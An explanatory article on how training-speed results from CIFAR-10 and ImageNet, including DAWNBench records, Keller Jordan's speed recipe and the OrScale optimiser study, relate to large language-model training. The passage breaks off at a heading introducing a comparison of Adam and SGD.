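# What training results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show about large-scale training

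## The datasets, the networks and what a claimed speedup means

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are two public collections of labelled photographs. Since about 2012, researchers have used them as the usual first test for new ways of training neural networks. A neural network is a function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts from random weights and repeats one step many times. In each step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient, computed with calculus, describes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little. A rule called the optimiser then uses the gradient to change the weights.

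Most proposals for faster training change part of this loop. Testing one on a small image network takes minutes or hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), while training a full-size language model takes weeks on a large cluster. So people test proposals on images first and hope that the results carry over. Whether they do depends on what the small runs consist of and what counts as "faster".

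### The two datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made CIFAR-10 at the University of Toronto in 2009. They took the pictures from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million thumbnails that other researchers had gathered from the web, and paid students to label them properly. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that do not overlap (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck). The training set has exactly 5,000 images of each class and the test set exactly 1,000. The download is about 160 megabytes. According to UCI, the dataset archive of the University of California, Irvine, its makers wanted it for evaluating generative models, and it was used to test image classification only later.

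ImageNet is far bigger than CIFAR-10. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started the project to collect photographs for most of the nouns in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and by 2014 it held 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Results reported "on ImageNet" nearly always refer to a subset with 1,000 categories, which the organisers of an annual competition chose and fixed in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size as 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk voted on whether each candidate picture showed the intended object. Some categories are narrow, including 120 breeds of dog. The photographs vary in size, but a network normally takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels, so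 one pass over the training set involves about 1,250 times as many pixel values as one pass over CIFAR-10.

The competition did much to make ImageNet the standard. Everybody had the same training images, the organisers kept the test labels secret, and a server scored the entries. In 2012 a neural network now known as AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, had a "top-5 error" of 15.3%, which is the share of pictures for which the right label was not among its five best guesses. The runner-up was almost 11 percentage points worse. After that, researchers used ImageNet scores to argue for their methods. They used CIFAR-10 alongside it because it was small enough for them to repeat an experiment dozens of times and, in those years, still hard enough to tell methods apart.

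The ImageNet test labels are secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation set, as do the papers behind the networks below for most of their experiments. Researchers therefore often choose their settings using the same images on which they report accuracy. The CIFAR-10 test labels are public, so researchers may be tempted to choose their settings on the test set.

### The networks

All the image networks here are convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter and typically 3 by 3 pixels, over the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. Each layer has tens or hundreds of filters. Between layers the network sets negative values to zero and occasionally halves the resolution. At the end, a "fully connected" layer, in which every input has its own weight to every output, produces one score per class. The loss is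 the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) tested its new optimiser on CIFAR-10 with a typical small CNN. The network has three convolutional layers with 64, 64 and 128 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, followed by a fully connected layer of 1,000 units. It has roughly 1.5 to 2.4 million weights, depending on how it treats the image borders, and most of them are in the fully connected layer.

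Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced VGG-16, a deeper version of the same design, in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. It has thirteen convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters, followed by three fully connected layers. Of its 138 million weights, 103 million are in the first fully connected layer. Training one of the paper's networks on ImageNet took two to three weeks on four GPUs. Versions for CIFAR-10 usually keep the convolutions but drop the large fully connected layers, which leaves about 15 million weights.

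Simply adding more layers stopped working at about this depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet and found that the deeper one did worse (28.5% against 27.9% error on the first guess), even on its own training images. They then added residual connections, in which a block of layers computes a correction $F(x)$ and the network passes on $F(x) + x$, so the block can leave its input unchanged if no correction is useful. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. He and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

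Two of the resulting networks recur throughout the literature on training speed:

- ResNet-20, for CIFAR-10, has nineteen 3 by 3 convolutional layers with 16, 32 and then 64 filters, a residual connection around each pair after the first layer, and one small output layer. It has only 0.27 million weights and reached 8.75% test error.
- ResNet-50, for ImageNet, uses blocks of three layers, in which a 1 by 1 convolution narrows the data, a 3 by 3 convolution works on the narrow version and another 1 by 1 convolution widens it again. It has about 25.6 million weights and reached 22.9% error, averaging its predictions over ten crops of each picture.

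Production language models use a different architecture, the transformer. It handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Its layers alternate between attention and a feed-forward part. In attention, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. In the feed-forward part, the same small network processes each position separately. Residual connections, one idea that carried over from image networks, run around both operations. The model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being the next one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token that actually followed.

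The example of a large model here is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026 and described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It is a "mixture of experts" model. The feed-forward part of each layer contains 384 sub-networks, plus one that is always on. Each token passes through the one that is always on and only six of the others, so the model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token.

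### The update rules

The oldest optimiser still in wide use is stochastic gradient descent, SGD, nearly always with momentum. "Stochastic" means that each step uses the gradient from a small random batch instead of the whole dataset. Write $\theta$ for a weight, $g_t$ for its gradient at step $t$, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\mu$ for the momentum, usually 0.9. Then

$$u_t = \mu\, u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, u_t$$

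The quantity $u$ is a running sum of past gradients in which older gradients count less. If the gradient stays constant, $u$ grows to $g/(1-\mu)$, which is ten times the gradient when $\mu = 0.9$. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the terms mostly cancel. The same $\eta$ applies to every weight in the network.

Adam gives each weight its own step size. Kingma and Ba keep two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

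$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both start at zero and so come out too small in the first steps. Adam corrects for this by dividing, $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$ and $\hat v_t = v_t/(1-\beta_2^t)$, and then updates

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The default settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second. Adam moves both by about $\eta$ per step, because the size of the gradient cancels in the fraction. When a weight's gradient is mostly noise, the average $\hat m$ is small next to $\sqrt{\hat v}$ and the step shrinks.

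AdamW differs from Adam in how it treats weight decay, the practice of pulling all weights slightly towards zero at every step. The traditional way to do this is to add a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss, which adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient. For SGD without momentum that is the same thing as shrinking the weights directly. In Adam it is not, since the extra term also goes through the division by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, and weights with large gradients then decay less than the others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, took the decay out of the fraction:

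$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}$$

Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are easy to misread. He and colleagues used 0.0001 with SGD and DeepSeek used 0.1, which looks like a thousandfold difference. What matters is the fraction by which a weight shrinks per step. At DeepSeek's peak learning rate of 0.0002 that is 0.0002 × 0.1, or 0.00002. At a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum 0.9 it is about 0.1 × 0.0001 × 10, or 0.0001, for the ResNets. The two are within a factor of five. (DeepSeek applies AdamW only to a minority of the weights and trains the rest with the newer optimiser Muon, at the same $\lambda$.)

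The learning rate rarely stays fixed during training. He and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 64,000 steps, starting at 0.1 and dividing by ten after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016), the same group trained on ImageNet and made the cuts after epochs 30 and 60, an epoch being one pass over the training set. DeepSeek raised the rate from zero over the first 2,000 steps (the "warm-up"), held it constant for most of the run, and lowered it to a tenth along a cosine curve near the end. Such schedules make comparisons difficult because error typically drops sharply just after a cut, so when a network reaches a target accuracy can depend more on the timing of the cut than on the optimiser.

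Batch size is the number of examples whose gradients the optimiser averages for one step. It is 128 images for ResNet-20, 256 for ResNet-50, and up to 94.4 million tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The random error in the average falls with the square root of the batch size, so halving it takes a batch four times as large.

Batch normalisation, finally, is part of the network itself. For each filter, it shifts and scales the outputs over the whole batch to mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and offset. Kaiming He and colleagues put it after every convolution and could train from random weights. Simonyan and Zisserman, without this layer, first trained a shallow network and used its weights to start the deeper ones, though they later found that better-chosen random weights would have worked. Batch normalisation has two side effects that matter for speed tests. During training,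 a network's output for one picture depends on the other pictures in its batch. Also, multiplying all of a filter's weights by a constant leaves the normalised output almost unchanged, so weight decay there works mainly by changing the size of each step relative to the weights. Transformers usually normalise each token's numbers separately, which avoids the dependence on the batch.

### Speedup in four currencies

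A speedup is a ratio. Fix a target, such as 94% test accuracy, and divide what the baseline (the established method, with its settings) spends to get there by what the new method spends. One can count the spending in steps, in data, in computation or in elapsed time, and the four answers can differ widely. Suppose a new optimiser needs fewer steps than the baseline, but each of its steps involves 30% more arithmetic and, because the extra arithmetic suits the hardware badly, takes 80% longer:

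| To reach 94% accuracy | Baseline | New method | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 6,000 | 1.67 |
| Images processed, at 128 per step | 1.28 million | 0.77 million | 1.67 |
| Computation, in units of one baseline step | 10,000 | 7,800 | 1.28 |
| Time, at 0.10 s and 0.18 s per step | 1,000 s | 1,080 s | 0.93 |

The paper's claim that its method needs 40% fewer steps would be true, even though training with it would take longer. In practice, Kingma and Ba found that SFO, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss, was five to ten times slower per step than Adam. SFO would have to reach the target in a fifth to a tenth as many steps to match Adam's training time.

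A speedup can also be in time alone. Simonyan and Zisserman split each batch over four GPUs and trained 3.75 times faster than on one, with exactly the same result, but the number of steps, the
amount of data and the computation stayed the same. If doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, the speedup is 2 in steps and 1 in data.

The ratio of training times also depends on the size of the run. An optimiser does its own work once per step, and the time this takes doesn't depend on the batch size, while the time needed to compute the gradient grows with the batch. In the example above, the new method adds 0.08 seconds to a step of 0.10 seconds. With a batch sixteen times as large, the gradient would take about 1.6 seconds, and the same 0.08 seconds would add only 5%. If the method still saved the same proportion of steps, which is far from certain, it would be faster by a factor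 of about 1.6, despite being slower with the small batch. So neither a good nor a bad time on CIFAR-10 guarantees the same result at scale.

A claimed speedup depends on the target as much as on the unit used to measure training. On the small CNN, Kingma and Ba found that Adam and an older optimiser, Adagrad, both cut the loss quickly in the first few epochs, but Adagrad then fell far behind both Adam and SGD. Adagrad therefore looks fast only if the target is easy enough to reach in those early epochs.

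A claimed speedup also depends on how well the baseline was tuned. Krizhevsky's first CNN for CIFAR-10 had an error rate of 18% without data augmentation (training on shifted or mirrored copies of the pictures). Jasper Snoek later took the same architecture, searched automatically for better values of the weight decay and other settings, and got 15%. Someone who compared a carefully tuned new optimiser with the original 18% would have credited the optimiser with that three-point improvement, even though better settings alone could produce it. Results also vary by chance. He and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet five times on CIFAR-10 and got an average error of 6.61% with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, so a difference of a tenth of a point between two single runs means very little.

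### The gap in scale

How much smaller are these test runs than the real thing? For ResNet-20, adding up the layers gives about 40.6 million multiply-adds to process one image. A multiply-add is two operations, and training costs about three times as much as just running the network, because computing the gradient takes roughly twice the work of the forward pass. The run covers 64,000 batches of 128 images:

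$$40.6\times10^{6} \times 2 \times 3 \times 64{,}000 \times 128 \approx 2\times10^{15} \text{ operations}$$

For ResNet-50, He and colleagues give 3.8 billion multiply-adds per image. Over the customary 90 epochs of ImageNet,

$$3.8\times10^{9} \times 2 \times 3 \times 90 \times 1.28\times10^{6} \approx 3\times10^{18}$$

In a transformer each active parameter takes part in about one multiply-add per token, so the same two factors give the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token. It leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro it should be good enough for an order of magnitude:

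$$6 \times 49\times10^{9} \times 33\times10^{12} \approx 10^{25}$$

That is nearly four million times the ResNet-50 run and about five billion times the ResNet-20 run. At a steady $10^{14}$ operations per second, a plausible round number for one modern GPU on work that suits it, the three would take 20 seconds, seven hours and three thousand years. (A network as tiny as ResNet-20 would not keep such a GPU busy, so its real time is longer.)

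| | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per example | 0.27 million | 25.6 million | 49 billion |
| Examples processed | 8.2 million images | 115 million images | 33 trillion tokens |
| Passes over the data | 164 | 90 | about 1 |
| Operations per example | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| Examples per step | 128 | 256 | up to 94.4 million |
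| Steps | 64,000 | about 450,000 | at least 350,000 |
| Total operations | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁵ |

The row for steps is surprising because the language model does not take vastly more of them than the image networks. Nearly all of the gap in computation comes from the size of each step, and a single full-size step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about ten times as much computation as the entire ResNet-50 run. This is mildly encouraging for studying optimisers on small networks, since an optimiser acts once per step and so acts a similar number of times in both settings. But each step of the language model changes vastly more weights, using a far less noisy gradient.

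The two also differ in how often they repeat data. ResNet-20 goes through the same 50,000 pictures 164 times, which gives a network many chances to memorise them. A 1,202-layer version built by He and colleagues had a training error under 0.1%, but its test error was 7.9%, against 6.4% for their 110-layer network. Fitting the training data faster is therefore not enough on CIFAR-10, and a method can win by fitting it in a way that generalises better. DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens from a corpus of somewhat more than 32 trillion, so almost every batch was new. With new data, the training loss is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text, and an optimiser that lowers it faster is less likely to be doing so through memorisation.

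Image papers report test accuracy, which depends only on whether the model's top guess is right. Language-model researchers mostly compare losses, which also depend on how confident the model was. A given gain in accuracy doesn't correspond to a fixed drop in loss, so a "1.5 times faster" result on one measure can't be compared directly with the same claim on the other.

CIFAR-10 also has the same number of images in every class, and ImageNet nearly does, whereas a language model predicts tokens from a vocabulary of about 128,000, a few of them extremely common and most of them rare. This imbalance affects which optimiser does well.

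Large runs can also go wrong in ways that a ResNet-20 cannot. While training DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden spikes in the loss, which they traced to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. They found two fixes that worked, but did not fully explain why. One adds about 20% to the time per step, and they switch it on only after a spike. A ResNet-20 has no experts to route between, so training it on CIFAR-10 would not have revealed this problem.

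## What a speed record on CIFAR-10 measures

Since 2017, people have competed to train a network to 94% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. The record has dropped from two and a half hours to about three seconds, a factor of well over 2,000. Much of this speedup came from faster chips, smaller networks, better software and some generous timing rules, but real improvements in training also contributed.

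### DAWNBench and David Page's ResNet

The contest began as part of *DAWNBench*, a benchmark from Stanford University's DAWN research group. Most earlier benchmarks measured either accuracy or the speed of individual operations. *DAWNBench* ranked entries by the time or money they needed to reach a fixed accuracy, which was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 93% top-5 on ImageNet. Entrants could change anything, including the network, the optimiser, the numerical precision and the number of GPUs.

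Stanford's own fastest starting entry, a 164-layer ResNet, took 2 hours 31 minutes on one Nvidia P100 GPU. When the first round closed in April 2018, a team from fast.ai, a small lab that teaches deep learning, had won with 2 minutes 54 seconds on eight newer V100s. That is 52 times faster, and the speedup can be roughly split into three factors. According to the Stanford DAWN leaderboard, the team's entry on a single V100 took 6 minutes 45 seconds, so going from one GPU to eight gave a factor of 2.3. Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) analyzed the single-GPU entry in *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*. They found that lower-precision arithmetic, larger batches and a cyclic learning rate made it 3.14 times faster than the same kind of network on a P100. The remaining factor of about seven presumably comes mostly from replacing the 164-layer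 network with a more suitable one.

The cyclic learning rate was the most interesting of these as a training method. It starts low, climbs slowly to a very high value while the momentum falls, and then comes down again, so the network needs far fewer epochs. *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (Howard, 2018) reports that the method failed its first test on a larger dataset, because the fast.ai team could not reach the required 93% accuracy on ImageNet with very high learning rates. The team instead started with small images and enlarged them during training.

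DAWNBench also left room for luck, because an entry needed only one successful run, which the entrant could pick from many. When Coleman and colleagues reran the top CIFAR-10 entries ten times each, the winning eight-GPU entry reached 94% in only five runs, and the single-GPU version did so in seven. They also found that the choice of target matters a lot. On ImageNet, aggressive learning rate schedules reached 91% or 92% up to twice as fast as the real entries, but never reached 93%.

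David Page of the British company Myrtle.ai then showed that training on a single GPU could be much faster. He started from the best single-GPU entry, by the fast.ai student Ben Johnson, which took 341 seconds. Cambridge Network's *Myrtle.ai sets new deep learning standard* reports a 4.5-fold improvement, and Page's leaderboard entry from November 2018 shows 75 seconds for a nine-layer ResNet. He later cut this to 26 seconds. The last DAWNBench record, from December 2019, was 10 seconds on eight V100s, which is 80 seconds of GPU time, three times as much as Page's final version used.

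Comparing times across different GPUs is also imprecise. Keller Jordan, who later took up the contest, estimated that Page's 26-second run would take about 10.4 seconds on the newer A100. But when Jordan (2023) rewrote Page's script for readability (*dawnbench_dpage.py*), the original and the rewrite both took about 15 seconds on an A100.

### Jordan's recipe, step by step

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (Jordan, 2024) tightened the rule against lucky runs by requiring an average accuracy of at least 94% over many runs. The clock starts when the program first touches the training data and stops when it has produced its predictions. The measured time excludes a warm-up run on dummy data and compiling the program, which can take several minutes.

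The network has 1.97 million weights in seven convolutional layers and one output layer, arranged much like a small VGG. Jordan trained it using SGD with momentum and batches of 1,024 images. This baseline needs 45 epochs with well-chosen settings and the usual random flips and small shifts of the images. He then added the following.

**Fixed whitening layer.** A 2 by 2 patch of a colour picture consists of 12 numbers, and these are strongly correlated because neighbouring pixels look alike. Before training, the program computes the covariance matrix of such patches and finds its eigenvectors $v_i$, with variances $\sigma_i^2$ along them. The first layer's filters are

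$$w_i = \frac{v_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}$$

so their 12 outputs are uncorrelated and vary by about the same amount. Twelve more filters are the negatives of these, which preserves information that the next step would otherwise discard. The filters never change during training. Without whitening, a learning rate small enough for overall brightness, which varies a lot, is too small for fine contrasts, which vary little.

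Identity initialisation sets the first filters in each later convolution to copy their inputs, so the signal passes through the untrained network intact. The remaining filters start with random weights.

**Faster biases.** The learned offsets in the batch normalisation layers get a learning rate 64 times higher than the other weights.

**Weight averaging.** Lookahead keeps a second, slower copy of the weights. Every few steps, it moves the slow copy part of the way towards the current weights, and training continues from the slow copy. Page's recipe had used a simpler version, a running average of the weights used only to make predictions.

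**Test-time augmentation** averages the trained network's predictions over six versions of each test picture (the original, two copies shifted by one pixel, and the mirror images of all three). The baseline already did this with two versions.

Training programs normally mirror each picture with probability one half in every epoch, so about half of the pictures appear the same way round in two successive epochs. Jordan's alternating flip mirrors pictures at random only in the first epoch, then switches each picture's orientation every epoch, so any two successive epochs show every picture both ways round.

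| Recipe so far | Epochs to 94% | Seconds on an A100 | Where the gain comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 18.3 | |
| + whitening layer | 21 | 8.0 | architecture, fitted to the pictures |
| + identity initialisation | 18 | 6.8 | optimisation |
| + faster biases | 13.5 | 5.1 | optimisation |
| + Lookahead | 12.0 | 4.6 | optimisation |
| + six views at test time | 10.8 | 4.2 | evaluation |
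| + alternating flip | 9.9 | 3.83 | data handling |
| + compilation | 9.9 | 3.29 | hardware use |

The total speedup is a factor of 5.6. Whitening contributes a factor of 2.3, the three changes to optimisation together 1.7, and the remaining items between 1.1 and 1.2 each. These shares depend on the order in which the features are added. Jordan also tested removing individual features from the finished recipe. Adding identity initialisation to the whitened baseline saved 3 epochs (21 to 18), and removing it from the finished recipe added 2.9 (9.9 to 12.8). The difference in epochs is nearly the same, but the speedup is 1.17 in the first case and 1.29 in the second. He found this pattern for every feature he tested except the six views. A trick's measured speedup therefore depends on the recipe, and it looks bigger when the recipe is already fast.

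Only some of these techniques could help someone train a large language model. Compilation surely carries over, and large runs already depend on it. The whitening filters exploit correlations between neighbouring pixels, whereas a language model starts from a learned list of numbers for each token. Alternating flip needs data that the network sees many times. Averaging over six views improves the score but not the network, which gets 93.2% without it. The remaining gain is the factor of 1.7 from optimisation, part of which comes from batch normalisation offsets, which transformers usually don't have.

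The run also lasts fewer than 500 steps, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's warm-up alone takes 2,000. An optimiser that wins here has shown that it makes fast progress in what would be the opening phase of a longer run.

The progress is still real. A 2011 method that reached 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 used 26 times as many operations as Jordan's does to reach 94%. Better chips can't explain this difference, because it is measured in operations. But reducing operations doesn't always reduce training time. Jordan found a change to his larger, 96% network that cut its operations by almost 20% but saved no time.

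### What happened on other datasets

Jordan tested only the alternating flip on ImageNet, using a ResNet-18. With lightly cropped training pictures, it raised accuracy after 16 epochs from 64.50% to 64.93%, the same gain as training for over 25% longer. With the heavier random cropping that is standard on ImageNet, it made no real difference (66.54% against 66.58%). Flipping of any kind didn't help there, since a network that never saw a mirrored picture got 66.78%. Heavy cropping also gave the best accuracy overall, so the alternating flip helped only in the weaker of the two recipes. On CIFAR-10, its benefit shrank when Jordan also blanked out random squares of the training pictures.

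To check whether he had tuned his method too closely to CIFAR-10, Jordan ran the 96% version on three other sets of small images. He kept the training settings the same, except that he turned off image flipping for the set of house numbers. His network beat the best published ResNet-18 results he could find on all three, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100 (79.27% against 77.54%) and by 0.2 points or less on the others. He acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because only his network averaged its predictions over several views of each image. The results still show that the recipe works on other 32 by 32 images. Jordan later lowered the CIFAR-10 record again with his optimiser Muon, and started a similar contest for a small language model.

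### ResNet-50 in MLPerf

On ImageNet, DAWNBench training times fell from over ten days to 2 minutes 38 seconds, a time set in March 2020 with a ResNet-50 on 16 cloud machines. Stanford closed the contest that month in favour of MLPerf, an industry benchmark it had helped create. More than 60 organisations supported MLPerf by then, according to Stanford DAWN's *Ending Rolling Submissions for DAWNBench*.

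MLPerf changed what a record means. As *GenAI for Systems* (2026) notes, DAWNBench encouraged inventive training methods, but made it difficult to compare hardware because everybody trained something different. MLPerf prescribes reference models and accuracy targets. A faster ResNet-50 time there mostly reflects more or better chips, faster connections between them and better software. ResNet-50 was among the original tasks in 2018, and MLPerf dropped it from the training suite in 2024, after adding large language models. So for most of those years it served mainly as a test of machines. (AlgoPerf, a later benchmark, fixes the hardware and compares the training algorithms.)

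Software alone can have a large effect. Using the library described in *FFCV* (2023), which stores and loads images more efficiently, ResNet-50 reached the same ImageNet accuracy as the best baselines in half the time. Training settings also matter. According to *ResNet strikes back* (2021), published accuracies for ResNet-50 on ImageNet range from 75.2% to 79.5%.

### Whether the test sets are worn out

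Researchers often choose their settings on the same pictures on which they report accuracy, so their methods might suit only those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets.

CIFAR-10.1, the new CIFAR-10 test set, contains 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the collection behind the original, with the same mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students took the role of the paid students who labelled the original. ImageNetV2 contains 10,000 pictures from Flickr, uploaded in about the same period as the original ImageNet pictures. Mechanical Turk workers checked them under the original instructions. Dozens of existing networks were then tested on both sets.

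Every network did worse. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the networks barely changed. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues highlight, none moved by more than two places out of about 30. On ImageNet, the best model came third on the new set and the fourth-best came first, while AlexNet stayed 64th. Straight lines fit the relation between old and new accuracy (in per cent) well:

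$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} \approx 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} \approx 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

By the first formula, a network with 94% on the original test set would get about 86% on the new one.

The slopes are strong evidence that researchers had not been fitting their methods to the old pictures. The newest and most heavily tuned networks lost the least accuracy on the new pictures, whereas such fitting should have made them lose the most. Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one. Chance can't explain the drops either, since it accounts for about one point at most on a test set of 10,000 pictures. Recht and colleagues conclude that their new pictures are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates for ImageNetV2, the accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones.

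An earlier experiment of theirs is some evidence against this, though it may be weak. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) added half of the new test pictures to the training set and retrained a VGG-16. Accuracy on the other half rose only from 84.9% to 85.06% in one attempt and 85.36% in another, which suggests that the new pictures don't differ much from the old ones. But this added only about 1,000 pictures to the original 50,000, which could easily have been too few to help with pictures that are just harder.

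The CIFAR-10 ranking is sound for networks that differ by several points. The new set gives little evidence about smaller differences, because 2,000 pictures leave an uncertainty of about a point. Recht and colleagues also didn't test speed recipes. Coleman and colleagues came closer to doing so when they tested two ResNet-50s from DAWNBench on 2,864 new Flickr pictures they had collected. The two networks got 92.6% and 91.9% top-5 accuracy, against 92.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so training for speed hadn't made them brittle, at least on ImageNet.

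### Luck between runs

Two runs with identical settings give different accuracies because random numbers determine the starting weights, the order of the images and the augmentation. The number that starts the random number generator is called the "seed", and when researchers say they used three seeds, they mean they trained three times.

Jordan trained his 94% network 10,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.01% and the standard deviation was 0.128 points, so nearly half of the runs fell short of 94%. DAWNBench's single-run rule therefore looks quite generous, because with the same spread, a recipe that averages only 93.8% would pass 94% about once in 17 attempts.

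Most of this spread comes from the limited size of the test set. Jordan estimated that with an unlimited supply of test pictures, the standard deviation would be only 0.029 points. The networks are almost equally good, but each gets a somewhat different set of borderline pictures right, and with only 10,000 pictures these differences don't fully average out. Picking the best of several runs therefore mostly selects a network that was lucky on those pictures.

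The remedy is to average over many runs. Jordan calculates that confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes about 133 runs if the standard deviation is 0.14. The estimate is optimistic because it treats the baseline's average as known exactly and allows only an even chance of detecting the gain. But 133 runs of his network take 7.3 minutes, compared with 11 hours for a typical ResNet-18. The speed record is therefore useful for detecting small gains, whether or not its tricks carry over to anything else.

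### A gain of 0.30 points from three seeds

*OrScale* (Lou and You, 2026) is a good example of how much one can read into a small gain. It modifies Muon, an optimiser that transforms each layer's gradient as a whole matrix. OrScale multiplies each layer's step by the ratio of the size of the layer's weights to the size of the unscaled step. Lou and You tested it on CIFAR-10 with "DavidNet", the fast ResNet that goes back to David Page. They trained for 24 epochs with three seeds and picked the best learning rate for each optimiser. OrScale reached 94.05 ± 0.08% accuracy, and the best existing version of Muon reached 93.75 ± 0.17%.

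The usual check divides the difference by its uncertainty:

$$t = \frac{94.05-93.75}{\sqrt{0.08^2/3+0.17^2/3}} = \frac{0.30}{0.108} \approx 2.8$$

Lou and You report the same value. A $t$ of 2.8 would be convincing with hundreds of runs, but three runs give such a poor estimate of the spread that $t$ would have to exceed about 3.3 to meet the usual 5% standard. Two equally good optimisers would differ by this much about 7% of the time, and the 95% interval for the true gain runs from −0.06 to +0.66 points.

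That calculation is a bit harsh because it leaves out some of the data on spread. Lou and You also tested ordinary Muon, AdamW and an older optimiser named LAMB. Pooling the spreads of all five optimisers gives a standard deviation of about 0.14, close to what Jordan found for a similar network. If all five vary equally, the 7% becomes about 2.5%. So OrScale probably does beat Muon in this set-up, but three seeds are too few to measure by how much. One run takes about two minutes, so twenty seeds for each optimiser would have settled the question in an hour and a half.

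Whether OrScale's central idea causes the gain is another matter. Lou and You also tried altered versions, on CIFAR-10 and on a language model with 125 million parameters:

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Language-model loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OrScale as tested on CIFAR-10 | 94.05% | 3.228 |
| Ratio that ignores the size of the actual step | 94.06% | 3.231 |
| Ratio based on raw momentum, first form | 93.84% | 3.252 |
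| Ratio based on raw momentum, second form | 93.83% | 3.230 |
| Weight decay kept separate from the scaled step | 93.55% | 3.305 |

The second version did just as well on CIFAR-10, even though it lacks the information that is supposed to make OrScale work. Lou and You say the two momentum versions amount to plain Muon with a different learning rate. These versions still scored about 0.1 points above the Muon baseline, so tuning and luck can apparently produce a third of the claimed gain.

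The table also provides a small test of whether CIFAR-10 results predict text results. The worst version comes last on both, but CIFAR-10 is little help in ranking the others. The two momentum versions tie on CIFAR-10 but differ by 0.022 in text loss, more than OrScale's 0.020 lead over Muon in the main comparison at that size. The table's text results come from single runs, but repeated runs at larger sizes varied by only about 0.002.

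Lou and You's CIFAR-10 ranking also doesn't include SGD, the optimiser that Page and Jordan used. Page's final recipe averaged 94.10% over 400 runs with SGD, in 10 epochs instead of 24. Whitening, averaged weights and mirrored test pictures helped it, so this doesn't show that SGD is the better optimiser. But it does mean that 94.05% on this kind of network is not in itself evidence of progress in optimisation.

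Results on larger language models are mixed. OrScale tied with Muon at 399 million parameters, and its loss was about 0.01 lower at 545 million and 1.1 billion. On a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, its loss was 0.130 lower, based on one run of each optimizer. Lou and You had predicted a larger gain on this kind of model because its layers differ more from one another.

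## Adam against SGD on image networks and on language models

Page and Jordan set their CIFAR-10 records with SGD, and He and colleagues trained the original ResNets with it. People who train language models have mostly used Adam or AdamW instead. In 2017, a prominent comparison on small networks advised against Adam for both images and text, which turned out to be bad advice for later language models. Subsequent experiments explain much of why it was wrong.

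### The case against Adam in 2017

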